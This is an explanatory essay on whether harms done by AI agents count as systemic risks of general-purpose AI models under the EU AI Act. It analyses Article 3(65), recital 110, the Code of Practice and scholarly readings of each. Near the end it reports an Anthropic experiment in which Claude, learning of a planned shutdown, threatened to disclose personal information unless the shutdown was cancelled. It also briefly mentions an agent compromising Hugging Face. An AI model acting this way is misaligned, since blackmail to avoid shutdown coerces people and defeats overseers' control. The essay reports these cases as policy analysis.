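# Do risks from AI agents count as systemic risks of general-purpose AI models under the EU AI Act?

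## What does the AI Act regulate, and where do agents fit in?

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. According to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*, the European Commission proposed it in April 2021, the Council and the European Parliament agreed on the text in December 2023, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. Under Article 2, which the law firm Osborne Clarke reproduces in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Act applies to providers that place AI products on the EU market wherever they are based, so a provider in California has the same duties as one in Paris. The Act does not cover systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

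Most of the Act works like product safety law, in that the riskier the use of a product, the more its maker must do before selling it. Late in the negotiations, legislators added a separate set of rules, now Chapter V, for general-purpose AI models. These models, such as OpenAI's GPT or Anthropic's Claude, can competently do a wide range of tasks, and other companies build them into their own products. The providers of the most advanced models must look for and reduce "systemic risks", which the European Commission describes as risks of large-scale harm. Legislators settled that wording before AI agents came into wide use, and the Act has no legal category for agents. So companies and regulators have to work out whether harm done by agents, or by people using them, is among the systemic risks that a model's provider must look for.

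### The parts of an agent

An AI agent is software built around an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools, with limited human supervision. While a chatbot returns text for a person to act on, an agent sends the email, runs the code or places the order itself. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 widely used agents. To be included, a product had to work with little oversight, break a high-level goal into steps, change things in its surroundings, and cope with loosely worded instructions. In practice, that meant making at least three tool calls in a row without human help and having write access to a computer.

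An online shop's coding agent, told to "fix the bug that stops customers from paying", writes code, runs tests, debugs, saves the result to the shop's code repository and perhaps installs it on a trial server. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) gives roughly this list of actions. In this example, three companies supplied or used parts of the agent. An AI laboratory trained the model, which takes in text and produces text, including computer commands. A start-up wrote the scaffolding, which is the code that passes those commands to a terminal, feeds the results back to the model, stores notes between steps and limits what the agent may access or change without approval. The shop bought the finished agent and connected it to its website.

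If the agent wipes the shop's order records, the fault could lie with any of the three. The model may have produced a reckless command, the scaffolding may have let it run without approval, or the shop may have shared a password it should have kept private.

Article 3 defines a different legal role for each company. The laboratory is the provider of a general-purpose AI model. The start-up is the provider of an AI system, meaning the working product, and the shop is a deployer, meaning an organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority. Under recital 97, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, a model becomes a system once somebody adds further components, such as a user interface. An agent built on somebody else's model therefore creates two regulated objects, as Nannini and colleagues point out, and the duties for each may fall on different companies.

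The European Commission takes much the same view in *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* It explains that an agent will typically contain a general-purpose model and also count as an AI system, so the rules for both apply. The Commission considers the existing definitions "sufficient to cover AI agents", though it calls its thinking "only preliminary".

Building an agent does not normally make the start-up a model provider. Even companies that modify or fine-tune a model become model providers only in exceptional cases, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Some companies provide both the model and the agent, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT Agent and Anthropic does with Claude Code. Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all of the 30 agents they studied relied on three model families (GPT, Claude and Gemini), so what the developers of those models do or fail to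 do at the model level affects most of the agents on sale.

### Rules for AI systems

The Act's rules for AI systems classify them by purpose. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* describe four levels of risk. Some practices are illegal, such as certain kinds of social scoring. High-risk systems are legal but subject to heavy obligations. For chatbots and generators of synthetic content, the only obligation is to disclose what they are. All other systems are free of obligations, and an estimate from when the Commission prepared its proposal put 85% of systems in this group.

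An AI system is high-risk if it is a regulated product, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one. It is also high-risk if its provider intends it for use in one of eight sensitive areas, which include hiring, education, policing and border control. Providers of high-risk systems must run a risk management system, keep logs, control data quality, design for human oversight, and reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Deployers have fewer duties. According to *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*, by the law firm DLA Piper, they must follow the provider's instructions and put competent people in charge of oversight.

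Nannini and colleagues matched nine types of agent to the rules they trigger. They put a coding agent under only the transparency duties of Article 50, plus the EU's separate law on the cybersecurity of digital products if its code ends up in one. A recruitment agent that ranks CVs is high-risk, so the full set of high-risk requirements applies. The duties depend little on how powerful the software is: those for a CV ranker on a modest model are far heavier than those for a coding agent on the best model available.

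Agents sold for no particular purpose are harder to classify. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, report that draft Commission guidelines of May 2026 would treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider consistently rules out high-risk uses in the instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer alone would not be enough if the rest of the material indicates that such uses are feasible and foreseeable. If the final guidelines keep this approach, many general-purpose agents could be classified as high-risk.

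### Rules for general-purpose AI models

Chapter V applies to the model itself, however it is later used. Under Article 53, every provider of a general-purpose AI model must keep technical documentation for the authorities and give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what it can and cannot do. The provider must also adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content used to train the model. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties, unless the model is classified as having systemic risk.

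That class is small, and the amount of computation used in training is the main test for membership. A provider whose model falls into it must notify the Commission and takes on four further duties under Article 55(1):

- **Model evaluation.** The provider must test the model with state-of-the-art methods. This includes adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave, so as to find and reduce systemic risks.
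- **Assessment and mitigation.** The provider must assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level, together with their sources, whether they stem from the model's development, its release or its use.
- **Incident reporting.** The provider must track serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, along with possible corrective measures.
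- **Cybersecurity.** The provider must protect the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on.

The question about agents depends mainly on the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks under Article 55. That duty extends to risks from the *use* of a model, and an agent is one way of using a model. Systemic risk is defined in a separate provision, Article 3(65), which ties the term to the capabilities of the most advanced models. A risk must meet that definition before the duties to assess and mitigate it arise.

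For incident reporting, Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI *system* that leads, for example, to a person's death or to serious harm to property. A single death is enough. Since a model is not a system, the model provider has to keep track of what happens in products that it may neither have built nor be running. This suggests that legislators meant providers to monitor more than the model itself, though it doesn't prove that they wanted the definition of systemic risk to include agents.

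Providers may show that they meet all four duties by following the Code of Practice, a voluntary document from July 2025 that describes the duties in detail. Most of the relevant providers have signed it, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

### Dates and fines

The two sets of rules take effect at different times, and the gap widened in 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules by more than a year in one case and a year in the other. The current dates below are from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, and the original dates are from DLA Piper.

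| Rules | Who owes them | Apply from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Banned practices (Article 5) | Anyone who supplies or uses the system | 2 February 2025 |
| General-purpose AI models (Articles 53 and 55) | The model's provider | 2 August 2025; the Commission can enforce them from 2 August 2026 |
| Transparency (Article 50) | Providers and deployers of AI systems | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk systems in the eight sensitive areas | Providers and deployers of AI systems | 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) |
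| High-risk systems in regulated products | Providers and deployers of AI systems | 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2027) |

Providers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. For newer models, the duties already apply in full. The Act's high-risk duties don't apply even to the recruitment agent until December 2027. Before then, anyone who wants to use the Act to *prevent* harm by agents can rely only on the bans, the transparency rules and Chapter V. Of these, only Chapter V contains a general duty to look for risks.

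Under Article 101, the Commission may fine a model provider that intentionally or negligently broke the rules up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also demand information, get access to a model to test it, require measures to reduce a risk, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. It says it prefers to start with talks with providers, which it calls "technical compliance dialogues", and keeps its formal powers for cases where talks are not enough.

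Enforcement also depends on who built the model and who built the agent. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the AI Office supervises all general-purpose models, as well as AI systems from the same provider as their underlying model. National authorities supervise most other systems. The AI Office therefore supervises both Claude Code and its model. For the start-up's coding agent, the AI Office supervises the laboratory and a national authority supervises the start-up. The start-up can report the laboratory to the AI Office through a dedicated channel.

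### What turns on the answer

Many agent failures are not systemic risks on any reading of the term. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude ran a vending machine at the headquarters of the *Wall Street Journal*. Claude lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish, but these failures concerned only the company using it.

Suppose instead that criminals use the coding agent to break into hospital networks in a dozen member states. If the risk of such attacks is systemic, the laboratory must already have tested whether the model could carry them out, judged how likely and how severe they would be, and taken measures to reduce the risk. A laboratory that negligently skipped this work could be fined even if no attack ever happened. If the risk is not systemic, the laboratory must still give the start-up information about the model,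 but Chapter V does not require it to look for the danger or do anything about it. Responsibility then lies mainly with those who build and use the agent. For a coding agent outside the high-risk class, their duties under the Act amount to little more than transparency, which would do little to protect hospitals from such attacks.

One difficulty with putting the duty on the laboratory is that, as Gardhouse and colleagues note, model providers cannot fully anticipate risks that arise only when somebody combines a model with particular tools and permissions. The start-up and the shop know those details far better. But Gardhouse and colleagues also argue that some risks are easiest to deal with inside the model, because otherwise every agent developer would have to build its own overlapping safeguards. That argument has some force, since nearly the whole market relies on three model families.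 It is weakest for harms that depend on a single deployer's careless setup, like the shop's password.

Days before the enforcement powers began, an agent running on two OpenAI models compromised Hugging Face, an American platform for AI developers. In *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, Soares (2026) presented the episode as an example of the systemic risks that the Act was meant to address. Whether it legally counts as one depends on how Article 3(65) defines systemic risk.

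## What makes a risk systemic in the Act's definition?

Article 3(65) of the AI Act defines systemic risk in a single sentence of 58 words. In the English text that the European Commission publishes, a risk has to meet four conditions:

1. Capability: the risk is "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models".
2. Market: it has "a significant impact on the Union market".
3. Cause: that impact comes from "their reach", or from "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on at least one of five interests, namely public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole.
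4. Spread: the risk or its effects "can be propagated at scale across the value chain".

A risk that fails any of these conditions falls outside the definition, however serious it is. Article 3(2) defines "risk" as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity, so a provider can't dismiss a catastrophe merely because it is unlikely. The duty to assess and mitigate in Article 55 covers systemic risks "at Union level", a limit that is not part of the definition.

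The Act's drafting history gives little help in interpreting the definition, so arguments about it rest mostly on its wording. In the German commentary *Verordnung der EU über Künstliche Intelligenz (KI-VO)*, Ukrow (2025) reports that "high-impact capabilities" did not appear among the definitions of the Commission, the Council or the Parliament before their final negotiations.

### Specific to high-impact capabilities

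Under Article 3(64), capabilities are high-impact if they equal or surpass those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The definition compares models with each other rather than measuring their impact, so the most advanced model would have high-impact capabilities even if it were harmless. The threshold also rises as the most advanced models improve. *Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025) calls the definition "recursive" because nobody can tell what it covers without knowing what the latest models can do.

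The phrase "specific to" is harder to interpret. On a narrow reading, a risk is specific to the most advanced models only if weaker models could not create it at all. The risk that a model invents a new way of breaking into power stations would qualify, but phishing emails and racist text would not, because models from years ago write both fluently. On a broad reading, the most advanced capabilities need only make a harm materially more likely or more severe. Phishing might then qualify if the newest models fooled far more people than older ones did. The condition would exclude only harms to which extra capability adds little, such as a chatbot insulting a customer.

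The chairs and vice-chairs who led the drafting of the Code of Practice's safety chapter come closer to the narrow reading. In a statement accompanying the text in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they call this condition the "core component" of the definition. They assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have the systemic-risk duties, and they asked the Commission to state that the duties apply only to risks specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. But they did not say whether a weaker model has to be incapable of the harm or just much worse at it.

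Ordinary English favours the narrow reading, since a disease "specific to cats" is one that dogs don't get. But the Act defines risk by probability as well as severity, which supports a broader reading. Suppose an older model gives an amateur hacker a 1% chance of shutting down a hospital, and a frontier model gives the same hacker a 20% chance. The kind of harm is the same, but the frontier model adds 19 percentage points to its probability, and that increase is arguably a risk specific to frontier capabilities. On the narrow reading, the risk would stop being systemic as soon as a weaker model gave the hacker any chance of success.

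The broad reading is better, as long as "materially" is treated as a real requirement, which means comparing the model with what people can already do using weaker models, search engines and textbooks. Both readings have the awkward result that a risk may drop out of the definition just as it becomes more common. When cheap models catch up with the frontier model, more people can cause the harm, but the frontier model adds less to it.

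### A significant impact on the Union market

The Union market is the EU's internal market, in which goods, services, people and capital move freely between member states. The English sentence can just about be read as requiring market impact only for the first of the two causes. On that reading, a risk would be systemic if it affected the market through "their reach", or if it had negative effects on something such as fundamental rights, whether or not it affected the market.

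The German version makes that reading very hard to defend. In the text that Ukrow reproduces, both causes come first, each introduced by "aufgrund" ("because of"), and the market impact follows with the verb that governs both causes. All language versions of an EU law have equal force, and courts compare them when one is unclear. The German text does contain an editorial slip, since, as Ukrow points out, it translates "high-impact capabilities" differently in Article 3 and Article 51. On this point, though, it matches the more natural reading of the English, in which market impact is always necessary.

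How much the condition excludes depends on what counts as an impact on the market. If only direct disruptions of trade count, such as halted deliveries or closed borders, then a disinformation campaign that swung a national election might not qualify. *Charting systemic risk management as a regulatory paradigm in EU digital legislation* (Palumbo, 2026) offers a reason to read the phrase more broadly. The EU adopted the Act mainly under Article 114 of its founding treaty, which lets it harmonise national laws for the sake of the internal market, and the Act may mention the market simply because of that legal basis. If so, there may be no real difference between risks that affect the market directly and larger risks to society that affect it indirectly.

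On Palumbo's reading, the condition still excludes harm too small to matter to the market and harm confined to countries outside the EU. An attack that shut down the hospitals in one Brazilian city would not count unless its effects reached Europe or the same capability also threatened European hospitals. The Act sets no numerical threshold for a "significant" impact.

The word "having" in the definition should be read to mean that the impact *would* be significant if the harm occurred. A very literal reading could limit the definition to harm already under way, since a risk that has not yet led to harm usually has no impact on any market. That reading can't be right, because the same sentence covers "reasonably foreseeable" effects.

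### Reach, or harm to a listed interest

"Their reach" could mean the reach of the models or of their capabilities. It can't mean the reach of the risk, because "risk" is singular in English and would need a different pronoun in German. A model's reach is roughly the number of people and companies that use it. A capability's reach would be vaguer, such as how far its effects extend, and even a model with few users could have capabilities with great reach.

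The first meaning has better support. Recital 110 refers to "model reach", and Annex XIII, which lists criteria for classifying models, measures reach by registered business users and end-users, as Palumbo notes. The choice of meaning matters less because a rarely used model can still qualify through its negative effects.

Wide use alone will rarely make a risk systemic. If half the small firms in Europe used one model for their accounts and it got a sales tax rule wrong, the impact on the market could be significant, and it would come from the model's reach. But weaker models make the same mistake, probably more often, so the risk is not specific to high-impact capabilities.

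Most disputes will therefore be about negative effects. These must be actual or "reasonably foreseeable", which excludes pure speculation. Foreseeability should be judged by what a competent provider would have foreseen. If it depended on what a particular provider knew, a company could reduce its duties by testing less.

Palumbo argues that the list of five interests, though it looks closed, is open in practice because "society as a whole" is so vague. On a narrow reading, the phrase covers damage to shared institutions, such as elections or the courts, but not thousands of unconnected frauds. On a broad reading, harm to enough people is harm to society, and the phrase excludes only isolated losses, such as those of the newspaper whose vending machine Claude ran.

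### Spread across the value chain

The value chain runs from the laboratory that trains a model, through the companies that build products on it, to those that use the products. The English text does not make clear whether the risk, the market impact or the negative effects have to spread along this chain. In the German text, the verb is plural and "risk" is singular, so the text most naturally refers to the impacts. The German is also slightly stricter, because it requires that the impacts can spread across the *entire* value chain ("die gesamte Wertschöpfungskette").

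Taken literally, this condition fits harm that passes from a model into the products built on it, much as a faulty airbag ends up in many makes of car. For example, a model might write the same hidden security flaw into thousands of programs. The condition does not cover a criminal who uses the laboratory's own chatbot to plan one attack, because that harm does not pass through products built on the model.

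A broader reading counts any way harm can multiply because a model is widely available. For example, many users may gain the same dangerous ability through many products, or damage to one company may spread to its suppliers and customers. This reading still excludes harm that stops with one victim. The literal reading would leave out most deliberate misuse, including several dangers that recital 110 names.

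### What recital 110 adds

The European Commission's *Recital 110* has three sentences, which differ in force. The first lists effects that systemic risks "include, but are not limited to". The second lists factors that influence the risks. The third lists dangers that "international approaches" have so far identified a need to pay attention to, which is a weaker claim than calling each of them systemic.

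| Item | What the recital covers | How it relates to Article 3(65) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Major accidents | Negative effects in relation to such accidents, along with serious consequences for public health and safety | Matches the listed interests of public health and safety |
| Critical sectors | Disruption of these sectors | Can affect public security and the market at once |
| Economic security | Negative effects on it, next to public security and democratic processes | Not a listed interest, so it has to qualify as part of public security or society as a whole, or through the model's reach |
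| Offensive cyber capabilities | Help with finding security flaws, exploiting them or using them in operations | Describes a capability; the other conditions still need checking |
| Loss of control | "Unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent"; models that copy themselves or train other models | Describes a source of harm without saying how large the harm must be |
| Tool use | Access to tools as a factor; also the effects of tool use, including control of physical systems and interference with critical infrastructure | Appears both as something that influences risk and as a danger in itself |
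| Autonomy | The model's level of autonomy | Only a factor that influences risk |
| Chain reactions | One event whose effects could reach an entire city, field of activity or community | Helps to explain "at scale" |

The recital also lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, harmful bias, disinformation, threats to privacy, and the spread of illegal, false or discriminatory content. Factors that influence these risks include misuse, how a provider releases a model, and how easily its guardrails can be removed. Risks can arise at any point in the model's life.

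The recital's mention of a city is one of the Act's few indications of scale, and it means a provider can't assume that only a continent-wide disaster counts. But the recital also requires a chain reaction, and the market condition in Article 3(65) still applies. A disaster in a major port would meet that condition much more easily than one in a remote town.

Some risks named in the recital fit the definition badly. Weak models also produce biased and false text, often more than strong ones do. If the words "specific to" limit the definition at all, much of that risk falls outside Article 3(65).

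### How far a recital can steer an article

EU courts settled the basic rule in disputes about ordinary goods such as cheese. In January 1990 a German company exported cheese to Yugoslavia and received an EU subsidy, known as an export refund. The customs office later demanded the money back because it considered the cheese a commodity for processing rather than commercial Gouda. One recital seemed to support the office, since it described the refunds as calculated for cheese that people would eat directly.

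In *Deutsches Milch-Kontor* (2005), the Court of Justice of the European Communities held that a recital has no binding legal force and cannot justify departing from a regulation's provisions or interpreting them "in a manner clearly contrary to their wording". Cheese for processing could therefore qualify for a refund if it fitted one of the product codes in the regulation.

Recitals still matter a lot when an article is ambiguous. In *Ziolkowski* (2011), for example, the Court of Justice used recitals to work out the purpose of the EU's directive on citizens' right to live in other member states. A court can do the same with Article 3(65), because several of its phrases have more than one plausible meaning.

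Recital 110 can support the broad reading of "specific to", because it describes systemic risks as increasing with a model's capabilities. That is a difference of degree, which fits "materially worse" better than "impossible otherwise". The recital can also support a generous reading of the market condition, because it mentions democratic processes, and of the value-chain condition, because it mentions intentional misuse.

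The recital cannot remove a condition from the definition altogether. If a company accused of ignoring discriminatory output answered that weaker models discriminate just as much, quoting the recital would not defeat that argument. Likewise, the words "autonomy" and "tools" in the recital do not establish that every autonomous product creates systemic risk.

### The same term in banking and platform law

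In finance, systemic risk has a more definite meaning. The economist George Kaufman and the legal scholar Kenneth Scott, whom Carey quotes, define it as the probability of breakdowns in an entire system rather than in its individual parts. For example, one bank's failure can bring down the banks that lent to it, until even healthy companies can't get credit. EU financial law uses the term for a possible breakdown of financial services that has "the potential to have serious negative consequences" for the internal market. Under that wording, potential harm is explicitly enough, whereas readers of the AI Act have to infer this.

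There is little reason for judges to require a cascade of failures, as they might if they applied the banking meaning of "systemic" to AI. That requirement would exclude one enormous attack on a single target. Article 3(65) does not mention a system, and chain reactions are only one item in recital 110. Carey also points out that financial systemic risk arises inside a network of institutions, whereas the risks of AI models arise partly from how the models interact with society.

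The Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online platforms, is a closer parallel. It requires very large platforms and search engines to assess their systemic risks at least once a year and to reduce them. According to Palumbo, it gives an open-ended list of examples of systemic risk rather than a definition. It also selects companies by their number of users, while under the AI Act a model with few users can create systemic risk because of its capabilities.

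The AI Act and the Digital Services Act (DSA) overlap when a platform builds a model into its service. A platform that meets its DSA duties is presumed to meet the corresponding AI Act duties, unless significant systemic risks emerge that the DSA does not cover.

Palumbo also asks what "systemic" adds to "risk" in the two laws. It could mean that the risk comes from a system, such as a platform or model with great reach, or that it threatens a system on which society depends. Palumbo thinks it covers both, because legislators would hardly have needed a new category just to describe where a risk comes from. This supports the narrower view of "society as a whole", in which scattered individual losses count only once they damage something shared. But Palumbo concedes that researchers have no unified theory of how digital technology endangers social systems, so providers have no agreed method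 for telling when losses have caused that kind of damage.

### Criticism of the definition

Carey argues that the Act turns uncertainty into a legal category instead of reducing it. Lawmakers did not know what harm general-purpose models would cause, so they wrote an open term and left others to decide what it covers. Much of that work falls to the companies that make the models. Carey expects them to concentrate on risks that engineers can measure and give less attention to threats to democracy or fundamental rights, which are harder to test for.

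Carey compares this with EU rules on the mesh size of fishing nets. The rules protected small fish to prevent overfishing, but scientists later questioned this approach because taking the larger fish damaged the genetic stock. The science of AI is even less settled, so any precise rule could soon be wrong. Carey also treats vagueness as a problem, because companies can't plan around a term whose meaning keeps changing.

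Part of this criticism concerns Article 51 rather than the definition in Article 3(65). Carey objects that the computing threshold for classifying models doesn't indicate which risks the law is meant to prevent. That is true, but the threshold determines which models the duties apply to. Article 3(65) does at least name the interests at stake. Its open wording also makes it possible to argue that AI agents are covered, whereas a precise list of risks from 2023 might have omitted them entirely.

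The Chair AI Regulation's *Fitting "Systemic Risks" into a Taxonomy in the EU CoP* summarises a more technical complaint by the legal researcher Theodoros Karathanasis (2025), who finds the definition unclear and repetitive. "High-impact" and "significant impact" seem to be the same requirement, though the first concerns a model's abilities and the second concerns the market. Karathanasis draws two competing interpretations from the wording, which differ on where the risk comes from and how far it must affect the market.

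Providers could exploit the confusion by admitting that a risk is significant but denying that it is systemic. They could argue that older models pose the same risk, that it would hardly affect the market, or that the harm doesn't travel down the value chain. Karathanasis proposes judging the Code's list of risks by five factors: market impact, societal impact, the two combined, propagation and context. These are useful headings, but they don't include a threshold for how much of each makes a risk systemic.

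The Commission's July 2025 guidelines contain neither an exhaustive list of systemic risks nor a full method for identifying them, as the law firm Paul, Weiss observed. Institute for Law & AI's *Announcing the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law* (2026) introduced a scholarly guide that sets out the competing readings of each provision. The guide launched in April 2026 with Chapter V, which contains Articles 51 and 55 but not the definitions in Article 3, and other provisions were to follow gradually. Its general editor, Christoph Winter, said that many of the most consequential provisions allow "more than one reasonable interpretation".

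### The test applied to a biological weapon

Suppose a chatbot has no tools and can only answer questions. Someone with a little training in biology wants to make and release a dangerous virus, and its model helps them overcome problems that would normally defeat a beginner.

The capability condition is the difficult one. On the strictest reading, the risk is not specific to frontier models, because some experts could do the work without AI and older models might give some help. On the broad reading, the provider has to find out whether its model makes success materially more likely. It could give one group of beginners the new model and another group an older model and a search engine, then compare how far each gets with harmless versions of the tasks. Recital 110 supports the broad reading because it refers to "the ways in which barriers to entry can be lowered", and a barrier can be lowered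 for something that was already possible.

A serious epidemic would easily meet the market condition, because it would close workplaces and disrupt trade between member states. The harm to public health is also reasonably foreseeable, since the Act itself mentions biological risks. How many customers the model has doesn't matter, because one user could be enough to cause the harm.

Whether the harm can spread "across the value chain" also depends on how that phrase is read. Read literally, it would exclude nearly every biological weapon, because a virus spreads from person to person rather than from a model to the products built on it. The recital's reference to biological weapons would then have almost no purpose. A court is more likely to accept that every product using the model can give people the same dangerous help, and that the damage would then spread through the whole economy. On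 that reading, the risk is systemic and the Article 55 duties apply to it.

Now suppose the same person asks only how a well-known poison affects the body. The frontier model gives an excellent answer, but so do older models and any good textbook. Although the subject is just as alarming, the new model adds almost nothing to the probability or severity of an attack, so the risk fails the capability condition. A provider that wants to rely on this argument needs to support it with tests that compare the model with weaker ones.

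## Can harm done by an agent be a risk of the model inside it?

The better view is that harm done by an agent can be a risk of the model inside it, but only where the model's advanced capabilities make that harm materially more likely or more severe. Article 3(65) ties systemic risk to the capabilities of *models*, and most agents are systems, so a laboratory could argue that an agent's actions are a matter for those who build and use the agent. The Commission and several scholars assume instead that the laboratory must take agents into account, though the Act doesn't say so explicitly.

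### The line between model and system

Recital 97 describes models as "essential components" of AI systems that "do not constitute AI systems on their own".

In *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents*, Hacker and Holweg (2026) use the computer science idea of a model as a mathematical function, y = f(x; θ), where x is the input, y is the output, and θ stands for the numbers that the developer sets by training. They assign everything else to the system, even a document search feature, because adding one leaves θ unchanged. A terminal, a memory file and permission to delete records also leave θ unchanged, so by the same reasoning they belong to the system.

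Other definitions in the Act are consistent with this. A company can place either a model or a system on the market, but only a system can be "put into service" or have a deployer.

Hacker and Holweg lean towards the view that harm done by an agent can be a risk of the model inside it. They describe systemic risks as properties of the model that spread through every system built on it and, like Gardhouse and colleagues, see efficiency gains in dealing with them at the source. They also conclude that agents are "generally exempt" from the duties in Article 55, but this concerns the company that builds the agent. The laboratory still owes those duties for its model.

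### Why an agent's harm can count

The best textual argument that harm done by an agent can be a risk of the model inside it is the word "use" in Article 55(1)(b) of the EU AI Act, which extends the provider's duty to risks from the use of its model. Hardly anyone uses a model except through a system. Adding a user interface is enough to turn a model into a system, so even a person who types a question into a chatbot is using one. If harm done through a system could never be a risk of the model, the duty would not cover a chatbot's help with a biological weapon, and the word "use" would cover almost nothing. Legislators can't have intended that, because recital 110 lists biological weapons among the dangers of these models.

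Recital 110 lists autonomy and access to tools among the things that influence systemic risk, which suggests that harm done by an agent can be a risk of the model inside it. An agent has more components than a chatbot and can act without a person carrying out each step, but the Act doesn't set a number of components beyond which harm no longer counts as a risk of the model.

This argument is limited because the word "use" appears in Article 55 but not in the definition of systemic risk. The word can extend the provider's search for systemic risks to agents, but it doesn't make every risk the provider finds systemic.

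In its published answer on how the Act treats agents, the European Commission states that a model's autonomy or tool use "can be decisive" when the Commission designates a model as having systemic risk. That statement concerns which models carry the duties under Article 51 and Annex XIII, not which harms meet the definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65). It is still indirect evidence that harm done by an agent can be a risk of the model inside it, because it would be odd to single out a model for its ability to act with tools and then let its provider ignore what the model does with them.

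In the same answer, the Commission writes that these providers' risk management duties include considerations about the model's autonomous capabilities and "its agentic use". But as support it cites provisions of the voluntary Code of Practice, not the definition of systemic risk. The Commission also calls its thinking on agents preliminary, and only the Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation of the Act. The AI Office has started to seek outside help with evaluating the safety and security of agents, through one lot of its recent call for tenders on AI safety.

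The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, made an early case for involving the laboratories in *Ahead of the Curve*, a report by Amin Oueslati and Robin Staes-Polet published in June 2025. Staes-Polet had presented the main argument that April in a talk, *Governing AI Agents Under the EU AI Act* (Staes-Polet, 2025). The argument is that Chapter V requires a laboratory to consider both the agents it builds and those that others build on its model. Staes-Polet's example of an agent built by others was AutoGPT, an early open-source agent program.

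The Future Society divides the work across the value chain. The laboratory maps the broad ways harm could occur, the company that builds the agent works out more specific scenarios, and the deployer may do little more than fill in a form. But Staes-Polet gave model providers a "particular responsibility" because of their resources and technical expertise. Nannini and colleagues quote the report's prediction that the technical standards then being prepared for AI systems "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents".

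Oueslati developed the argument further with Kathrin Gardhouse and Noam Kolt. They argue that the Act applies to agents but suits them badly, because it assumes that a product has clear boundaries, that its risks stay fairly stable after release, and that it is easy to tell which company is responsible for what. Even so, they regard the duties on providers of systemic-risk models as the Act's most significant response to agents that perform unreliably. They make a similar point about misuse, since these providers decide when to release a new capability and who gets access to it.

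An Anthropic experiment described by Gardhouse and colleagues shows why some safeguards have to be in the model. Anthropic gave Claude a broad goal, such as promoting American industrial competitiveness, and access to a simulated company's emails. Claude learned from the emails that the company's leaders planned to shut it down, and threatened to disclose unrelated personal information it had also found there unless the company cancelled the shutdown. The scaffolding was ordinary, since many office agents can read and send email. A start-up that built such an agent could restrict its access to the mailbox or require approval for each message, but it couldn't retrain the model not to use blackmail.

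Gardhouse and colleagues acknowledge that laboratories can't handle everything. Filters and refusals work best against a single harmful request, and much less well when an agent does damage through a long series of steps that each look harmless. Once a laboratory has given customers access to a model, access controls don't determine how those customers build it into agents.

These are good reasons for wanting laboratories to share the work, but a harm must still meet the definition of systemic risk. A laboratory may be the company best placed to prevent a harm that has nothing to do with high-impact capabilities, for example by training an older model to be more careful with file names. Where the wording of Article 3(65) is open, a court could give weight to the fact that a safeguard works only at model level, but it could not drop one of the conditions for that reason.

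### What speaks against it

No prominent author has argued in print that harm done by an agent cannot be a risk of the model inside it. Some premises for that view come from scholars who reject the conclusion or don't draw it, and the rest have to come from the text of the Act.

The same harm can concern both the rules for models and the rules for systems, much as a defective brake can concern both the company that made the brake and the company that made the car. One reconstructed argument against this is that recital 97 separates the two sets of rules, so a harm that occurs only after somebody has built a system should fall under the rules for systems. The chatbot example already counts heavily against this argument. The recital also contains an answer: when a company builds its own model into its own system, the duties for models continue to apply in addition to those for systems.

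A more serious argument is that the harm came from the agent's scaffolding, or from a customer who granted too many permissions, rather than from the model. Hacker and Holweg point out that scaffolding determines how a model uses tools, draws on memory and plans its steps, and that it may add risks which the rules for models don't capture. They offer this as a reason to consider new rules for widely used "base agents", but a laboratory could use the same observation to defend itself.

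That defence will sometimes succeed, but not as a general rule. Article 3(65) doesn't require the model to be the only cause of a harm, and Article 55 requires providers to assess the *sources* of systemic risks, in the plural. If a model can break into a hospital's network once somebody gives it a terminal, the terminal and the model's skill are both causes. The defence is much stronger where almost any model would have done the same damage with the same permissions.

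Laboratories could also object that they can't foresee every agent that someone might build. Gardhouse and colleagues agree, but still want model providers to do their part. The Act doesn't require that much foresight, since Article 3(65) refers to "reasonably foreseeable" negative effects. A laboratory can know that customers give coding agents access to terminals and live databases, especially if it sells a coding agent itself, even though it can't know that a particular shop will reuse a password.

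The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code of Practice that covers systemic risk, applies only to providers of models, and its recitals state that it isn't relevant for AI systems as such. But signatories recognise that their assessments should include, "as reasonably foreseeable", the system architecture and other software into which somebody may integrate the model. The chapter's glossary also treats versions of a model with access to different tools as versions of the same model, and it defines "use" to include use by others. A laboratory that has signed the Code would therefore struggle to argue that it needn't consider tools, though one that hasn't signed can still argue this because the Code can't change the meaning of the Act.

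It remains unclear how much foresight a risk assessment requires. In *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents*, Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026) ask the AI Office to explain exactly what the assessment must cover when it considers "foreseeable" integration into agents.

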